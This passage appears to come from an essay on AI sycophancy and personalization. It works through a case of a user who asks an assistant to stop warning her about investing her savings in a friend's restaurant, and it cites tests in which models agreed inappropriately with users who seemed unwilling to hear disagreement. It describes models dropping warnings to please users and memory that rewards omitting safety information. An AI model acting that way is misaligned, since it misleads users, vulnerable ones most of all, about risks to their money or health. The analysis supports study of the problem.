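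The argument that adults may choose a one-sided source, as they do when they buy a newspaper, is strong when the user has asked for a particular viewpoint. It is much weaker when the software has guessed the viewpoint from old conversations, because people can't object to the omission of options they never saw. A reasonable default is therefore to narrow answers only when the user asks. For questions that call for correction or disagreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues go further and suggest that providers may need to summarize profiles differently or leave them out.

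### A user who wants to hear no more doubts

Suppose a woman plans to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant. An AI assistant warns her that the restaurant may fail and she could lose everything. She asks it to stop raising doubts, and repeats the request each time it mentions the risk.

The user has a good case for asking the assistant to stop repeating its warning, because it is her money and she has already understood the risk. But her requests are evidence only about what she wants to hear, and repeating them does not make the restaurant a safer investment. A provider that treated the warnings as a matter of tone would let her turn them off completely, while one that treated them as facts would have the assistant repeat them indefinitely.

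It makes more sense to let the user decide how often the assistant mentions a risk she already knows about, but not what it says when the risk matters to a question she has asked. The assistant can help with the menu and the lease without mentioning the risk again. If she asks whether the plan is sound, it should give the same assessment as before, and it should not inflate sales in a financial forecast to please her. If the lease would make her personally liable for years of rent, the assistant should tell her once, because that is new information.

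The published rules support the same approach but leave much to judgment. The Model Spec lets a model push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, while respecting the user's final decision. Anthropic's constitution generally favors the user's autonomy when a legal activity endangers only that person. It also lets users turn off suggestions to seek professional help if there are no signs of risk. If the woman wrote that she had not slept for days and could not fail, her request would deserve less deference. People in her state, like the vulnerable users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, may be the ones who most reward a model for dropping its objections. Neither company sets a number of warnings after which a model should stop.

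Current models are more likely to give in to such a user than to nag her. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages from people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14 percent of messages from people who seemed open to it.

The assistant's memory could make this worse. A note that she "prefers encouragement" would affect answers on every subject. So would a personal weight learned from ten thumbs-down ratings on warnings. If she asked a month later whether she could drink alcohol while taking a painkiller, an answer without the necessary warning might get a higher reward than one with it. The assistant should note only that she knows the restaurant may fail and does not want reminders while working on the plan, and it should delete the note when that work is finished.
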